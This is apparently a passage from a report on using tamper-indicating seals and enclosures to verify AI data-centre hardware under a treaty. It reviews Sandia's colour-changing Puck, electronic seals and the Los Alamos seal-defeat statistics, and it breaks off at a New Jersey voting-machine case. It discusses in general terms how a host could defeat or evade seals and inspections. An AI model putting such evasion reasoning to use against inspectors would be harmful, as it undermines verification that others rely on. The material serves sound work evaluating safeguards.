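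Changing the batteries in an RMSA also requires opening its case, which registers as tampering and makes the seal destroy its keys. Inspectors would therefore have to load new keys after each change. If each of the 12,500 chassis in the data centre described earlier had its own RMSA, and batteries lasted four years, staff would open more than 3,100 seals a year for batteries alone, more than the 2,000 repairs assumed for the whole site. EOSS avoids this by keeping its main batteries outside the protected housing.

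Electronic seals also age. *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*, by Smartt, Brotz and colleagues, examined what it would take to keep EOSS reliable in Germany for another decade, including possible upgrades. The IAEA still seeks bids for the simpler technology, and its tender notice *Fibre Based Optical Seals* set a deadline of 5 June 2026.

### What the electronics add for an adversary

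Hymel counts the sophistication of active seals as an advantage because it makes an attack more complex, but it also gives an adversary more parts to attack. A COBRA has a cable, a body and a reference picture to protect. An RMSA adds keys, firmware, a clock, a radio link, a translator and review software, as well as the people who load the keys. Someone who copied a key before deployment could sign convincing messages for a seal that no longer closes anything. An adversary could also block the radio, which would delay discovery of an opening but not prevent it, since the seal keeps its own record. If harmless interference blocks the signal every week, staff may stop investigating.

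The reader is also a target for attackers, because inspectors tend to trust it. Sandia's handheld device exchanges a challenge and response with the seal. This exchange confirms that the seal holds the right key, but not that the loop passes through the right container.

Little has been published about vulnerability reviews of these models. According to the IAEA's handbook, an independent body assesses every sealing system the agency authorizes, but the handbook gives no defeat times or costs. Sandia had vulnerability specialists repeatedly review the design of the RMSA's family of sensors before the formal assessment that any such device must undergo. Schoeneman concluded that the sensors were imperfect but the best available at the cost. In *Next Generation Remote Monitoring Systems Program Development of the Secure Sensor Platform* (2009), he expected later assessments to be shorter because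 the sensors share components. A flaw in a shared component would also be present in every sensor that uses it.

EOSS went through qualification tests of temperature, humidity, vibration, shock and electromagnetic emissions, which show whether a seal withstands its environment but not whether it withstands an attacker. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States similarly tested the COBRA's cable, body and reader for possible use at Mayak, a Russian store for fissile material. Its report left out the results of a parallel vulnerability assessment at Los Alamos. The Russian authorities would have had to accept the American test results before anyone could use the seals there. A state asked to put foreign seals on its AI servers would probably want to take some apart first, and an inspectorate that relies on keeping their design secret would have to decide whether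 to allow it.

Some types of optical seal have a known vulnerability. A seal from Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses quantum effects to close it, according to Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging*. Sandia has worked on its own version, presented in *Fiber-Optic Quantum Seal* (Urayama, Brif and colleagues, 2021) as a way to detect tampering at large storage sites. An older Sandia design, the passive Python seal, added tamper resistance that commercial fibre seals lacked, according to *Python Fiber-Optic Seal* (Tolk, Insch and colleagues). These sources don't establish how long a COBRA or an EOSS would resist a capable state, which a buyer would need to know.

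### A fibre through a rack

A fibre loop suits a rack because it can be long, thin and cut to fit. One cable could pass through a fitting on each of nine chassis, or through the handles of the front and rear doors, and return to a single seal. In the example of 100,000 accelerators, with eight to a chassis and 72 to a rack, the site would need about 1,400 seals at one per rack, instead of 12,500 at one per chassis. Up to 32 EOSS seals can share one connection, so 44 connections would cover every rack.

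The drawback is that a technician must open the loop for all nine chassis to reach one. If 2 percent of accelerators develop faults each year, this would happen to each rack about 1.4 times a year. A COBRA would need replacing each time, whereas an EOSS can be closed again and keeps its record of openings. If the operator has announced a repair for Tuesday afternoon and the log shows a single 25-minute opening at 14:10, an inspector can match the two, and a camera linked to the seal could provide pictures of the work. The operator would need to explain an opening at 03:00 with no repair scheduled, or a fan replacement that took four hours.

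The log doesn't record what the technician did in those 25 minutes, or whether the cable went back through all nine fittings. Somebody has to check the rack, which is presumably why the IAEA wants its inspectors to verify an operator-attached EOSS before anyone detaches it. If inspectors visited monthly and applied the same rule to racks, about 6 percent of repairs would be needed before an inspector had checked the previous closure. Those repairs would have to wait for the next visit or an extra one.

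## Sandia's colour-changing seal and tamper-indicating enclosures

A fibre loop through nine chassis shows whether anyone has slid one out of the rack. But if someone takes off the rack's side panel, cuts into a chassis, changes a board and repairs the metal, the loop stays closed and the seal passes inspection. A tamper-indicating enclosure is designed to reveal such a repair. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, a Current Survey*, note that researchers had paid less attention to enclosures than to seals, although the two matter equally.

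An enclosure can be as small as the body of a seal or as large as a room. To protect a room, inspectors could coat the walls with a material that shows damage and put seals on the doors, or they could install microwave or infrared sensors that detect a person. These sensors must keep a record that nobody can erase, because the room looks the same once the intruder has left. A pressure sensor is useful only if a hole would change the pressure inside, and a light sensor only if the inside is always dark. Neither suits a server chassis, which has vents and indicator lights.

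### The inspector's own instruments

The IAEA has used enclosures longest on its own equipment. It leaves cameras and detectors in buildings that the host controls, and in 2016 it had more than 1,400 surveillance cameras in use. A host who got inside a camera could feed it false pictures. Inspectors put loop seals on the cabinets that hold such equipment, and the cabinets and housings have to protect against entry anywhere else.

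Many of these housings are anodised aluminium. Anodising turns the metal's surface into a layer of aluminium oxide. A cut or drilled hole exposes the bare aluminium underneath, which has a different texture. The IAEA uses this material for its cameras and the RMSA seal. It also has equipment cabinets with a powder-coated finish, which is hard to repair invisibly.

The agency's current camera, the Next Generation Surveillance System, also has a fibre mesh in its walls that the electronics monitor continuously (Smartt, Corbin and Livesay, 2020, *Visually Obvious Tamper-Indicating Enclosure based on O2-Sensitivity*). According to the IAEA's handbook, everything sensitive in the camera sits in one electronically sealed core module, and other people can replace the remaining parts without casting doubt on the pictures. A monitoring device on an AI server could use the same design, so that the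 host's own technician could replace a failed power supply while the core stayed sealed.

The IAEA can choose the material and shape of a housing that it owns, but a host's equipment usually comes in a standard case that the host may not let anyone coat or modify. AI servers belong to the host, so using many of the methods that work on the IAEA's cameras would require the host's consent or the manufacturer's help.

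### Looking for a repaired hole

Inspectors check the new camera's housing by sight and touch, on both its outer and inner surfaces (Corbin, 2021, *Novel Tamper-Indicating Materials*). This is slow, and equipment in a working plant picks up scratches. Smartt told Rock-Torcivia (2025, *R&D 100 Winners protecting nuclear materials*) that inspectors can struggle to tell ordinary wear from tampering. The reflective particles in a COBRA seal work because a camera can capture the whole seal at once, but Smartt and Gastelum think the same method would be unworkable on a large cabinet panel. Inspectors may also be unable to reach the back or underside of a large object.

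An eddy-current probe can help inspectors find tampering. It induces small currents in metal and measures the response, which changes if someone has cut, drilled, plugged or re-welded the metal. *Visually Obvious Tamper-Indicating Enclosures based on O2-Sensitivity* (Smartt, 2020) includes an eddy-current image showing plugs 1 and 2 millimetres across. The method works even on containers that were not designed to indicate tampering, provided the inspector has an earlier reading for comparison. However, it needs a conductive wall, and the host may refuse to admit the instrument.

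The IAEA also has a laser system that maps the pits, cracks, corrosion and dents on a container's surface in three dimensions. Software compares the map with a reference to check whether anyone has cut the container open and welded it shut again.

Either instrument could probably detect a repair to a chassis, but an inspector would have to pull the server out of the rack to reach its sides. If removing and examining each server took half an hour, checking all 12,500 chassis in the earlier example would take 6,250 hours, or about three and a half years of one person's work. Checking a random sample would take less time, but the host would have to shut down every server in the sample.

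Another approach is to wrap the object. Sandia has a shrink wrap made of several films with different ink patterns. An inspector heats the wrap and then photographs it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory designed a cover of conductive fabric with nodes that measure its electrical resistance, so that a hole changes the reading. Both might suit spare boards in a storeroom, but they would block the air that cools a running server.

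### Walls that bruise

Sandia's researchers wanted an enclosure wall that would show damage at a glance, and they modelled it on a bruise that never heals. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response*, the 2021 final report on the project's first phase, lists the difficulties. Enclosures come in odd shapes, and either the inspectorate or the facility may own them. The material has to survive rough handling, and an adversary must not be able to repair it.

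The team's first idea was to embed tiny capsules of a metal salt in a plastic that contained a colour-changing chemical. Breaking the capsules would release the metal and stain the plastic. One suitable chemical was hard to make, with a yield of only about 5 percent, and another, which the team could buy, would not dissolve in the epoxy. The team then kept the capsules for a coating to spray or paint onto existing surfaces, possibly including circuit boards, and turned to oxygen as the trigger for enclosures made from scratch.

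The oxygen method uses the chemical L-DOPA, which in an alkaline solution reacts irreversibly with oxygen to form melanin, the brown pigment in skin and hair. The researchers put drops of the solution into silicone, which oxygen passes through easily, and enclosed the silicone in epoxy, which lets very little through. After they drilled into the epoxy, the drops turned from faint yellow to dark brown over 22 hours. Because oxygen keeps spreading through the silicone, one small hole eventually discolours the whole piece, and the inspector doesn't have to find the hole.

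The team later replaced the drops with water beads, the absorbent plastic used in nappies, soaked in the same solution. It also built complete enclosures, which won an R&D 100 research award in 2025. According to Sandia Lab News (2026), the US National Nuclear Security Administration is funding work on a prototype. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tamper Indicating Material for High-Value Assets* (2026), a sales sheet from March, puts the material at level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which usually means that a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. The laboratory was still looking for commercial partners and testing the material in extreme temperatures and strong ultraviolet light.

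### The Puck

The Puck is Sandia's attempt to make a loop seal with this material. It is 30 millimetres across and 15 high, about the size of the metal cap seal, with a clear 3D-printed shell similar to acrylic. The researchers chop coloured beads in a kitchen-style blender and soak the pieces in the L-DOPA solution inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet without oxygen. They then mix the pieces with silicone, pour the mixture into the shell and glue on the lid. The silicone sets in about a day, fixing the pieces in a random arrangement that identifies the seal, since a forger would have to reproduce the position of every red, blue and green speckle.

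The inspector attaches the Puck without tools by threading the wire through it twice, once on each side of the loop. Each passage has a soft plug at either end. The wire pierces the plugs, which should close around it tightly enough to keep air out. Inside, small teeth like those of a cable tie let the wire slide forward but not back. If somebody pulls hard enough to move it, a printed cone behind the teeth collapses and lets in air. The Puck therefore turns black if anyone drills into it or removes the wire.

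White and colleagues say the plugs were the hardest part to design because each has to let a wire through and keep air out. In an early version, the wire stopped partway through the seal and may have drawn air into the mixture like a straw.

### What the tests found

White and colleagues assembled 83 Pucks for testing. One turned black by itself after leaving the glovebox, and four more turned black when the team inserted the wires. A seal that is already black when the inspector opens the box does little harm, but the inspector would have to insert the wires on site. If about 5 percent failed at that step, as in the test, an inspector fitting seals to 12,500 chassis would have to replace some 600 of them. Most false alarms in earlier trials appeared within two hours, so the inspector would also have to wait, or come back the next day, before relying on a new seal.

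The seals survived drops of up to 3 metres and a crushing force of 350 pounds. When the team drilled a hole 1.6 millimetres wide to simulate an attack, the seals turned black within one to two hours.

However, the designers' drilling test checked the chemistry and gives little indication of how a skilled adversary would fare. Smartt and Gastelum wrote in their survey that an enclosure which depends on its internal environment fails if an intruder can restore that environment. The Puck depends on the absence of oxygen, so a vulnerability assessment would have to include an adversary who can keep air out. White and colleagues report no such assessment.

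Heat was a bigger problem. The team kept Pucks at five temperatures for up to four days, removing two from each every 24 hours. Those at −30, 30 and 40 °C looked unchanged, but those at 55 and 70 °C darkened visibly. They were not as dark as a drilled seal, and they still turned black when the team drilled them. The IAEA's 2020 requirements go up to 150 °C.

Pucks also darkened at room temperature, but more slowly. After three or four months, some were dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for attacked seals. To find the cause, the team built 85 more in 17 designs (the slides from White and colleagues list 14 designs of five seals each). Some had fewer plugs or a different filling, and others had clear nail polish over the plugs. The slides list five false alarms after three days and about 20 after 128 days. Only Pucks without plugs still looked fresh after four months, but no wire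 can go through them.

The researchers suspect that the printed plug material dries out. It is soft when new but becomes rigid and brittle within a few months, and probably porous enough to let in a little air. They planned to try other rubbers and plug shapes. This is less of a problem for enclosures than for the Puck, because a wall with no wire through it needs no plugs. But an enclosure around a working computer would still have cables, and each would need a passage that stays airtight for years.

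The slides also suggest that the darkening could help identify a seal, since its pattern would be hard to copy. That seems optimistic, because an inspector identifies a Puck by comparing it with a photograph from the day it was fitted, and the comparison gets harder as the speckles darken.

Gradual darkening also weakens the evidence against a real attacker. A host who had drilled a Puck in the third month could blame the darkening on age, and the inspector would have little evidence to refute this. The inspectorate would miss attacks if it ignored dark seals and accuse innocent operators if it treated each one as a breach. The host could also darken every seal in a room by letting the room get hot.

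### Behind an AI server

The temperature of the cooling air gives a rough estimate of how hot a seal on a server might get. The air's temperature rise is the heat given off per second divided by the mass of air passing per second and by the heat a kilogram of air absorbs per degree. Based on the figure from Petrie and Aarne quoted earlier, eight of Nvidia's B200 chips give off up to 9.6 kilowatts. If fans push half a cubic metre of air a second through the chassis, the air warms by about 16 °C, from 25 °C at the inlet to about 41 °C at the outlet. With half the airflow, it would leave at about 57 °C. Processors, memory and fans add more heat.

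A Puck on the back of an air-cooled rack would therefore be at a temperature between one that left the seals looking unchanged after four days and one that visibly darkened them. Four days is a short test, and if darkening takes months at room temperature and days at 55 °C, it might take weeks at 40 °C. The heat would be worse inside the chassis, close to the chips. Liquid cooling would help, because most of the heat would leave through pipes.

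The front of the rack, where cool air enters, is a better place for the seal. Even there, the inspectorate would have to replace each Puck about every three months because it darkens. Putting one on every chassis would take 50,000 seals a year, almost twice the number of seals and containment systems that the IAEA verified in 2024. Putting one on every rack would take about 5,600, which is more manageable, but an inspector would have to visit each rack four times a year. A cap seal has no such limit, and for now it is the better choice for a server, even though an inspector cannot see at a glance whether it is intact.

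A better plug might change this. Sandia's 2026 sales sheet, which covers the material in general, gives no results from the temperature tests then under way. In 2020, Smartt and colleagues also described replacing some or all of the water in the L-DOPA solution with glycerol or glycols, which boil at higher temperatures. One mixture of glycerol and water stays liquid from −46 to 112 °C and changed colour just as well. This widens the temperature range in which the liquid works, but it would not stop air from leaking past a plug.

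### SecuritySeal and later work

Sandia had already tried an electronic approach to the same problem. In June 2015 it announced SecuritySeal, a film slightly larger than a credit card that sticks across the opening of a container. According to Sandia, the seal is based on a physical unclonable function, like the electronic enclosures described earlier, and its private key depends on the electrical resistance of a network in the film. A digital reader checks the seal remotely. The seal needs the key to respond correctly, and lifting or sliding the film changes the key.

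The film protects only the surface it covers. A version large enough to wrap a chassis would come closer to an enclosure, and Sandia said it could make the film larger. Heat might again be a difficulty, because electrical resistance changes with temperature, and the film would raise false alarms if it produced a different key whenever a server was busy. Engineers can correct for such drift, and Sandia's licensing list includes a 2016 patent on doing so in physical unclonable functions. Sandia's announcement gives no results from heat or attack tests.

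SecuritySeal does not appear to have been taken up, as nobody seems to have announced a licence or deployment in the eleven years since its launch. Its inventors, Jason Hamlet and Todd Bauer, had the idea in 2009 and were looking for companies to license it in 2015, with help from a Department of Homeland Security programme. Nextgov's *Physical security tech goes nuclear* reported that summer that the seal had already been "used" to protect dismantled nuclear weapons. This was probably a mistake, because Sandia described protecting those weapons as the purpose of the research and called the device a prototype. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security*, which lists the laboratory's security technology for licensing, did not name SecuritySeal in July 2026, but it included a 2013 patent on binding a hardware device to a physical structure, which may cover the same idea.

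Work elsewhere has continued on seals that derive their identity from their own material. *Development of tamper-indicating devices to support the modernization of nuclear inventory management* (2025) describes seals for metal containers that combine a physical unclonable function with a radio tag. A tag reader could scan many containers at once without a clear view of each and send the results straight to an inventory database. That would suit racks of identical steel boxes. The project had a conceptual design and was starting to make its own devices.

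Sandia and Oak Ridge have also built a larger version of the Puck with a radio chip inside. The chip turns a radio signal into a vibration on its surface and back again, so it needs no battery. Smartt explains in *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* that an inspector can read the seal's identity from a distance and check that the wire is intact. The laboratories designed it for dry stores of spent fuel, which have many casks and expose inspectors to radiation. In a data centre it could speed up inspections, although the inspector would still have to examine the walls. If a seal had darkened, the inspector could also check the wire for further evidence.

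## The Los Alamos tests of 244 seals

Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team tested whether a person could open a seal, close it again and get it past an inspector, whereas Sandia's engineers drilled into their own Pucks to learn whether the chemistry worked. Johnston led the team at Los Alamos from 1992 and later at Argonne National Laboratory. Its clients included more than 30 American agencies and companies, as well as Euratom and the IAEA. The results are discouraging, but the median attack time of 43 seconds is less relevant to a data centre than it seems.

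### How the team worked

*Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) lists an artist, a former car-body repairer, an industrial psychologist, physicists, technicians and students among the team's members. They first found out how people really used a seal, asking junior staff because managers often had an idealised picture. They then handled the seal and proposed attacks without criticising each other's ideas, dropping the impractical ones later. The last four of the twelve steps were to perfect the attacks, demonstrate them, test them rigorously and test the countermeasures. Clients rarely paid for these four steps, which were slow and expensive and made security managers uncomfortable.

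The team counted at least 105 kinds of attack, most of which fall into ten classes. Some are the attacks on manufacture, application and records described earlier. Others include picking a seal open without damage, opening it and hiding the damage, interfering with the electronics or the reader, and waiting for the staff to make a mistake. A counterfeit usually only has to match what the inspector looks at, which is much easier than copying the whole seal.

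All the published attacks were low-tech, which Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, define as using fairly inexpensive tools and supplies that the public can buy. The definition also allows an ordinary machine shop and any help the manufacturer gives to anyone who asks. Some attacks needed the hand skills of an average artist or artisan, but many did not. One person could carry everything required, sometimes in a trouser pocket. Ten years later, the team had access to a national laboratory's equipment but had still not found a seal that required a high-tech attack, according to Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*.

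### What counted as a defeat

Whether an attack succeeds depends on how the seal is inspected. If the team knew who used a seal and for what, it tested attacks against that user's actual field procedure. Otherwise it followed the manufacturer's recommendations, and if there were none, it wrote a procedure that it judged typical.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) summarizes how the team knew that its 393 attacks worked. For 7 percent of them, real users or inspectors failed to detect the attack in rigorous blind or double-blind tests. For another 7 percent, they missed the tampering in less formal examinations. Users agreed that a further 22 percent were viable after watching a demonstration, and another 30 percent after a briefing. For the remaining 34 percent, the team had no user to ask and relied on its own experience.

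Inspectors therefore had a real chance to catch the tampering and missed it in only about 55 of the 393 cases. The other attacks may also work, since a user who concedes this after a briefing presumably knows what the inspectors look for. But agreeing that an attack sounds plausible is weaker evidence than failing to spot it, and a third of the attacks were judged only by the people who devised them.

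The team also graded each defeat by the closest inspection it would survive. Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, describe four types:

- Type 1 fools an inspector who follows the usual procedure.
- Type 2 survives an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal.
- Type 3 survives an examination of the inside as well, after the inspector opens the seal.
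- Type 4 survives the best forensic analysis available.

About 15 percent of the 289 defeats the team had demonstrated by then were type 4, meaning Johnston and Garcia could not identify any method that would reveal them, though they concede that nobody can prove none exists. The scale helps in judging the IAEA's change of seal. In Vienna, staff open the old cap seal and look inside, which is enough to expose a type 2 defeat. An inspector who checks a seal on site leaves it closed, so the seal reader has to make up for the missing internal inspection.

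### From 79 seals to 244

The team first published results in the 1995 paper *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, which covered 79 passive seals. The team had learned to defeat all of them. In 1996 Johnston and Garcia reported on 94 seals, of which 28 were adhesive tapes, 18 were metal cables and only three were electronic. They had demonstrated between one and three defeats for each seal.

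By 2002 the count was 198 seals and 289 attacks. The 198 is almost certainly a running total that includes the earlier 94 seals, although the abstract of *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) calls the 198 "additional". Adding the two figures would give 292, but the team gave its total as 213 in 2005 and 244 in 2006.

| | 1996 round | 2006 round |
|---|---|---|
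| Seal designs | 94 | 244 |
| Attacks demonstrated | 132 | 393 |
| Attacks behind the averages | All 132 | The fastest on each seal |
| Mean time | 4.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Median time | Not reported | 43 seconds |
| Longest time | 125 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | Mean $56 | Mean $78, median $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | Much less than the first | Mean 62 cents, median 9 cents |
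| Time to devise the attack | Not reported | Mean 2.3 hours, median 12 minutes |

The fastest attack in 1996 took three seconds, and the attacks cost from 15 cents to $750. Johnston's 2006 magazine article puts the median cost of a repeat attack at 5 cents instead of 9, a negligible difference.

The mean time fell from 4.3 minutes to 1.4 most likely because the team changed what it averaged, rather than because seals got worse or the attackers got better. The 1996 mean includes every attack, even a slow second or third method on a seal that the team could already defeat quickly, whereas the later mean includes only the quickest method for each seal. The same change explains how the longest time could drop from over two hours to half an hour.

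Means are also much higher than medians in the 2006 round, because a few difficult seals raise the mean. Half the seals were defeated with no more than $5 worth of tools and supplies, but the mean was $78. Half the successful attacks took the team no more than 12 minutes to think of, although learning to do them well often took much longer.

Of the 244 designs, 46 (19 percent) were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world. Los Alamos uses "safeguards" to cover a state's protection of its own material as well as international inspections, so the 46 are not all IAEA seals. The summary figures combine these seals with tapes and plastic straps, so they don't establish how long a metal cap seal or an EOSS would resist attack.

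### Why paying more bought so little time

The team also plotted defeat time against the price of the seal. The correlation coefficient was 0.08 in 1996 and 0.10 in 2006, so a straight-line relation with price accounts for 1 percent of the variation in defeat time in the 2006 data. Each extra dollar added about 0.27 seconds on average. At that rate, an operator who spent $10 more on each of 12,500 chassis seals would pay $125,000 and gain less than three seconds per seal.

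A seal's level of technology was also a weak predictor of how long it took to defeat. In his Moscow talk, Johnston gave a correlation coefficient of 0.19 between the two, so technology accounts for under 4 percent of the variation in defeat time. In the 1996 data, each extra dollar in a seal's price went with about 50 cents more in attack costs, with a correlation coefficient of 0.31.

A straight-line fit is crude here because prices in the 2006 set vary by a factor of 10,000, so a few expensive seals can tilt the line. The result also describes only the seals on sale, and doesn't mean that spending money to fix a known weakness would be a waste. Much of an electronic seal's price pays for features that defeat time doesn't measure, such as a dated record of openings or the ability to be read from another building. An inspectorate might reasonably pay for these features, but a seal that has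 them isn't necessarily harder to defeat.

### What 43 seconds leaves out

The attack times include only the attacker's work at the container, not practice or preparation in a workshop. They are for one well-rehearsed person working alone, so a thief attacking a seal for the first time would be slower. A second person would have sped up some attacks and hindered others.

Several things could have made the seals look more secure than they were. Johnston and Garcia point out that an assessment has no natural end, and that assessors can't know whether they have found the best attack. Clients sometimes gave the assessors a single seal and wanted it back undamaged, while an adversary can get many, since most manufacturers give away samples. When companies sent inspectors to take part in a test, they tended to choose their best ones, who knew something unusual was happening.

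Johnston and Garcia also mention that people seldom use a seal on its own. A storage site may also have fences, guards and alarms, and the team's defeat times apply only to the seal. In a data centre under inspection, however, the guards and the fence belong to the host.

### Seventy-one specialists and some tampered packets

At a 2006 conference on security seals in Santa Barbara, California, the team showed food and drug products to 71 specialists in tamper detection and asked which ones had been tampered with. Sonia Trujillo, a student on the team, had done the tampering quickly, with simple materials and tools. Johnston and Warner report that the specialists' answers were statistically the same as random guesses.

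The products were shop packaging, which the team considered cheap and unimaginative, so the result doesn't transfer directly to safeguards seals. But it does weaken the case for relying on experience alone. The participants had spent their careers on the subject and, unlike an inspector on a routine round, knew that some of the products were suspect. Johnston's explanation is that inspectors need to know the likely attacks on the particular seal they are checking, and to have handled attacked examples.

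### Training and small changes

The team thought 60 percent of its attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures and another 27 percent had feasible ones that were harder or more expensive. That leaves about one in eight without a practical countermeasure. More of the countermeasures changed the protocol for using the seal than changed the seal itself, such as giving each inspector a genuine seal for comparison.

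These percentages are less clearly trustworthy than the attack results. Rigorously testing countermeasures was the last of the twelve steps, and clients seldom paid for it. Johnston and Garcia warn that a countermeasure can introduce new weaknesses, and that checking for them properly would require another assessment after the change, which rarely happens. The 60 percent is therefore an informed judgement by people skilled at breaking seals, who may have been less skilled at predicting whether a tired inspector would follow a better procedure.

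Johnston and colleagues found that many users did not try countermeasures because they were unwilling or unable to pay for the training, samples and practice. Johnston and Garcia describe a manager who is alarmed by a demonstration, calms down on hearing that there is an easy fix, and never applies it. Manufacturers also have a reason not to publish countermeasures, since doing so draws attention to the weakness.

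### How seal users and the IAEA responded

By the team's account, some managers denied the results and others concluded that seals were useless. Johnston rejected both reactions in 2006, writing that seals could be quite effective if people used them correctly. Johnston (2014) was harsher. In *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific, viable solutions*, a letter to Physics Today, he wrote that he had seen no evidence that current tags and seals were useful beyond "security theater", meaning security for show. He thought resourceful hobbyists could defeat them, let alone a nuclear state. The two statements are compatible if users never adopted the better practices, which was roughly his complaint.

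The IAEA appears to take counterfeiting seriously. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, carries an account of Sandia's "bruising" material that describes the agency as concerned that somebody could bypass and repair its devices, or counterfeit them. The requirements it published in 2020 for a new loop seal address this concern. Its old cap seal was also examined closely after removal, which is one of the protections Johnston recommends.

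Even a seal that a host could defeat may have uses. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) argues that weak measures can be a first step when negotiators can't yet agree on strong ones, and that they get inspectors inside facilities, where informal observation and conversation are valuable. An inspector replacing seals in a data centre will also see any new cabling or empty racks. However, inspectors could do most of this without seals.

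The 2006 figures are twenty years old and predate both the IAEA's field verifiable seal and the Puck. Johnston and Warner still presented them unchanged in 2010, after the move to Argonne. The independent assessments that the IAEA requires should include newer tests, but without published defeat times, outsiders can't tell whether the new seals would resist the same attacks better than the old ones.

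### A host with months to spare

Defeat times matter a great deal to a haulage company because a thief at a lorry park may have only a few minutes before the driver returns. A seal that takes half an hour to defeat is probably safe from him. A host under a treaty, however, has the container to itself. The slowest attack in the 1996 study took 125 minutes, and a host could carry it out more than 300 times in the roughly 43,000 minutes between monthly inspections.

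Defeating the seals would also be cheap. If the seals on all 12,500 chassis in the earlier example were no better than the Los Alamos median, one practised person could defeat them all in about 150 hours, at 9 cents per seal. Ten technicians would need two long days. At 30 minutes per seal, the ten would need about four months, and a host with more staff could finish sooner.

The chance that the inspector will notice can deter such a host. Suppose one seal takes 30 seconds to defeat, but an inspector detects the attack half the time. Another takes 30 minutes to defeat, but an inspector detects the attack only 1 percent of the time. A host who attacks ten of the first kind has a 99.9 percent chance of being caught at least once, if the inspector checks all ten and the checks are independent. With the second kind, the chance is under 10 percent. The haulage company should buy the second seal,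 and the inspectorate should buy the first. The Los Alamos summaries rank seals by the time needed to defeat them and contain no detection rates, so they aren't enough to make this choice. The four types of defeat are a better guide because they at least relate an attack to the inspection that would expose it.

The time an attack takes matters again when an EOSS logs openings or a camera covers the rack, because the host then has to hide the attack inside an authorised repair. A quick attack fits easily into a 25-minute visit to change a fan, so the inspectorate would want the camera to show what the technician's hands were doing.

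Inspectors who are told to be more suspicious detect more attacks but also reject more genuine seals. In the test with ancient clay sealings, volunteers rejected too many even though they knew that only a small minority were fake. Johnston and Garcia consider a false accusation about as undesirable as a missed attack in most uses of seals. If inspectors wrongly rejected 1 percent of seals on 12,500 chassis, they would raise 125 false alarms in every round, and each would need a further check before anyone accused a government of cheating.

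Unlike an ordinary thief, a host under a treaty can also call on the expertise of a whole state, as Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) point out in *Nuclear safeguards and security*. In some cases inspectors may only watch while the host's staff attach a seal. A dishonest installer could leave the seal not quite closed or switch it for another by sleight of hand, and few seals take account of this. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, noted that few seals seemed to be designed with disarmament in mind. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, judged that seals and standard encryption together did not protect a monitoring instrument's data well enough, particularly from electronic and physical attacks.

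### Seals that start with a secret

Johnston's own answer to these problems was the anti-evidence seal, which stores a secret from the start and erases it when the container is opened. The best-developed version, the Time Trap, is a small battery-powered device that goes inside the container. An inspector could put one in a crate of spare accelerator boards.

The device first picks a random key from 65,535 possibilities and displays it once. The inspector writes it down, out of the host's sight, and closes the crate. Every minute the device combines the key with the time to calculate a two-letter code, but displays nothing. If a technician opens the crate at 14:10, light reaches a sensor and the device erases the key within microseconds. The screen then permanently shows 14:10 and the code for that minute.

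The technician can close the crate again, but the inspector who opens it three weeks later expects to see the current time with its correct code. To fake this, the host would have to know the code for a future minute. The code has two letters, each from a set of 13, so a blind guess has a 1 in 169 chance of being right. Knowing the code for 14:10 helps little, because about 400 different keys would have produced it. An identical device wouldn't help either, because the host wouldn't know what to program into it. To disguise two crates, the host would have to guess both codes, with a chance of about 1 in 28,600.

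Other prototypes give a response that can be checked. When an inspector enters a password, the Blinking Lights Seal returns a number that the inspector already has on file. The Talking Truck seal's reader speaks one of 135 company slogans, partly to keep the inspector's attention on the truck instead of the reader. With the Time Trap, headquarters can withhold the correct code and ask the inspector to report what the screen shows. This catches inspectors who falsely claim to have checked a seal, which is a risk when the job consists of thousands of identical boxes.

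Some safeguards seals, such as the EOSS and the RMSA with their self-erasing keys, already work partly on this principle. In a 2005 paper reprinted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Johnston counts the COBRA, with its random fibre pattern, as a kind of anti-evidence seal. He adds that seals of this type are often easier to counterfeit than people assume, and that their readers are fairly easy to deceive.

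In 2006, the parts for a Time Trap cost $8 and those for a Blinking Lights Seal cost $5. Only four designs got beyond a proof of principle. The laboratory's "high" rating for the Time Trap's security came from the seal's inventors, and Johnston and Garcia had themselves warned that people who test their own products seldom find much wrong with them. Johnston and Warner list several problems, including battery life, false alarms, the handling of secret keys, the possibility that an intruder will get past the sensors, and the fact that "nobody is interested in better seals". No electronic seal can reliably distinguish a failed battery from an attack, so every dead battery would need an explanation.

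The Time Trap would suit a crate of spare boards, which is dark inside and should stay shut. A running server is never dark inside, so the device would need a different sensor there, perhaps one that detects the movement of a magnet on the lid. Repairs are a bigger obstacle. When a technician first opens the chassis for an authorised repair, the device erases its secret and displays a time that the inspector can compare with the maintenance log. It then records nothing until an inspector comes to set a new key, and in the meantime the host can open the chassis as often as it likes. The covers that some researchers propose for accelerator boards also erase a secret when someone opens them, but the accelerator needs that secret to run.

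## Seals on New Jersey's voting machines

The Los Alamos team tested seals mostly as products, and its published summaries include little about what any one customer did afterwards. New Jersey's case is documented more fully. From 2008 the state put commercial seals on its voting machines to stop anyone from replacing the chips inside, and it kept changing the seals as an expert witness, the Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel, defeated them. Appel testified for a state legislator, a voter and two peace groups that had sued the state in 2004. *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011) is his account. He was one side's expert, but he and Johnston, who also testified, carried out several of the defeats in front of the judge.

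### Inside the cabinet

The machine was the AVC Advantage, made by Sequoia Voting Systems. New Jersey had about 11,000 voting machines, according to The Packet Group's *Judge orders more tests of N.J. voting machines*. Voters pressed buttons, the computer added up the votes, and a removable cartridge carried the totals to a central office. The machine made no paper record, so a recount could only repeat what the computer had stored.

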